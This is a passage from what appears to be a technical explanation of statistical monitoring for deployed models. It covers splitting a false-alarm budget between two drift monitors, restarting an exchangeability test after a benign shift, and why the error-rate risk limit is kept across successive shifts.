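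Oda divides the budget α equally between his two monitors, so each has to reach a wealth of 2/α. At α = 0.05, this raises the threshold from 20 to 40 and lengthens the wait for an alarm by about 23%. An operator can divide the budget unequally if one kind of false alarm is worse than the other.

After a benign shift, she may want to restart the exchangeability test with the new data as its reference. If she wants to limit false alarms over the model's whole life, each restart needs its own share of the total false-alarm probability she allows. But she shouldn't reset the risk limit too, because three successive shifts could each raise the error rate by 4 percentage points, within a tolerance of 5, and together raise it by 12.
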